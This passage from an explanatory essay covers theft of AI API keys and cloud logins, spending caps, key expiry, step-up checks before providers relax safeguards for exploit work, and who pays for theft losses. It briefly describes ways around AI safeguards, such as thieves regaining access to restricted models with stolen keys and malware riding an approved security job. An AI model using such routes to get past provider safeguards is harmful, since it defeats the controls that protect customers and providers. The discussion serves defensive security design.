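A stolen administrator login is more serious because the thief can remove the limits. On Google Cloud, anyone with the right permission can lift a cap after it takes effect, and the cap then stays off for the rest of the month unless somebody raises the amount. Moving a project to another billing account deletes its caps. Anthropic's tier caps should be harder for a thief to get around, because the customer has to ask Anthropic to raise them. Companies can reduce the risk by not giving everyday developer accounts permission to change caps.

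Permanent keys remain popular because they are easy to use. A developer can create one in a minute and paste it into a program. To set up federation with Anthropic, an administrator needs an identity provider and must create a service account, register the provider and write a rule. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* presents federation as suitable even for a two-person startup, and describes a login command for developers working on their own computers. But a beginner who follows an old tutorial will still create a key, and Anthropic lets customers choose "Never" as its expiry date unless their organisation forbids it.

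Okta argues that providers should stop issuing credentials that never expire, because modern alternatives are now almost as convenient. Okta sells such alternatives, and they may be less convenient than it suggests for a student with a weekend project. Less drastically, providers could make new keys expire after 30 days unless the customer chose otherwise. This would break some forgotten programs, but it would also disable many of the forgotten keys that thieves find.

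### Checking again before dangerous work

Banks often ask customers to confirm their identity again before a large transfer. An AI provider could do the same before relaxing its safeguards. For example, a security engineer who wanted help writing a working exploit might have to touch a hardware key, which would unlock that help for one project for an hour. A thief with a copied API key would still get ordinary answers but couldn't unlock help with exploits.

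Anthropic and OpenAI mostly check customers before giving them access to restricted models. Their closest measure to a check on each dangerous use is the hardware key that OpenAI requires of individual Daybreak members, but it protects only the login.

Automation is the main difficulty, because AI agents can work for hours without a person present, and an agent that had to stop for a fresh check every hour would be much less useful. As a compromise, the engineer could approve a whole job in advance, naming the systems the agent may test and how long the work should take. The provider would relax its safeguards only for that job. It would still need a reliable way to tell which system a request concerned, and malware could wait until the engineer approved a job and then send its own requests. If the checks came too often, people would start approving them without reading them.

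Still, only the few approved security teams would need these checks, which makes them more practical than a fresh check for every API customer.

### Who pays

The account holder usually bears the loss, at least at first. AWS's standard customer agreement has long made customers responsible for activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS's breach of the agreement caused it. OpenAI's terms for vetted cyber customers are similar. Unit 42 says victims have very little recourse to recover the money and that the cost could bankrupt a small business. It doesn't say how many victims asked for a refund or how many got one.

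Most published accounts of these thefts give the charges but not what the victim finally paid. Providers can waive charges as a favour, so the totals may overstate some victims' losses. Sometimes the provider bears the cost from the start, as when METR's attacker used up free credits from the model developer.

US federal law, by contrast, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. For debit cards, the limit is $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days of learning about it, and higher after that. If the credit card rule covered API keys, the team in Mexico would have owed $50 of its $82,000 bill. The rule probably doesn't help in such cases, because the thief never uses the victim's card. The provider charges a card that the customer gave it, under a contract that covers all use of the account.

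Card rules are also an imperfect model for business customers, because a company that gives cards to ten or more employees can agree to different terms with the bank. American rules on business wire transfers may be a better comparison. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss from a fraudulent transfer. Otherwise, the bank usually does. A customer who turns down a reasonable procedure and insists on a weaker one can also bear the loss. A similar rule for AI would make the provider pay if it issued a permanent, uncapped key by default, and the customer pay if it had chosen to remove a cap or an expiry date.

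### Whether billing the victim weakens security

A provider charges the same price for a token whether a customer or a thief uses it. Suppose serving $100,000 of model use costs a provider $40,000. If the victim of a theft pays the bill, the provider makes $60,000. If the provider refunds the whole bill, it loses $40,000. Safer defaults also have drawbacks for the provider, since a cap can interrupt a paying customer and an extra setup step may send a new one to a competitor. A provider that can pass the loss from theft to the victim therefore has less reason to adopt them.

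Banking offers some support for this argument. In 2006, Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, who studied the economics of computer security, pointed out that American banks had to prove a customer wrong about a disputed transaction, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. American banks suffered less fraud even though they spent less on security, apparently because they spent the money more effectively.

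OpenAI's record on caps also fits the argument. Customers lost a protection they had relied on, and OpenAI did not restore it until July 2026. But OpenAI may have had a technical reason. In the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, one developer suggested that delays in usage data had made the old limit unreliable.

Providers have their own reasons to prevent theft. They have limited computing capacity, so requests made with a stolen key can slow down or displace those of paying customers. Some victims can't pay the resulting bills, and others switch providers. Resellers of stolen access undercut the official price, although many of their buyers would never have paid it. Theft also lets banned users regain access, which matters to a company that has promised governments it will control its most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI already disable many leaked keys automatically,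 which costs them revenue whenever a thief would otherwise have used the key at the victim's expense.

The default caps are weaker evidence of concern for customers. They are lowest for new customers, who are the most likely not to pay, and Anthropic removes them for its largest customers. A company worried only about unpaid bills might have designed similar caps.

The other reply is that customers control their own secrets. A provider can't stop a developer from pasting a key into public code, and developers who knew they would get a full refund might take less care. Some would cheat by selling access to a relay, then reporting a theft and asking for a refund, and the provider would find the claim hard to disprove.

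These replies are good reasons not to make providers pay for every loss, but they don't justify billing the victim for losses that only the provider could have prevented. When Google gave old public keys access to Gemini, the developers had followed Google's instructions. The ten-minute delay in Google's caps is a smaller example. A customer who sets a $10,000 limit pays for any spending above it during the delay, though only Google can make the limit work faster. If providers had to cover spending above a customer's cap, they would have a direct reason to enforce it quickly. Customers would still bear losses below the cap, so they would still have a reason to protect their keys.
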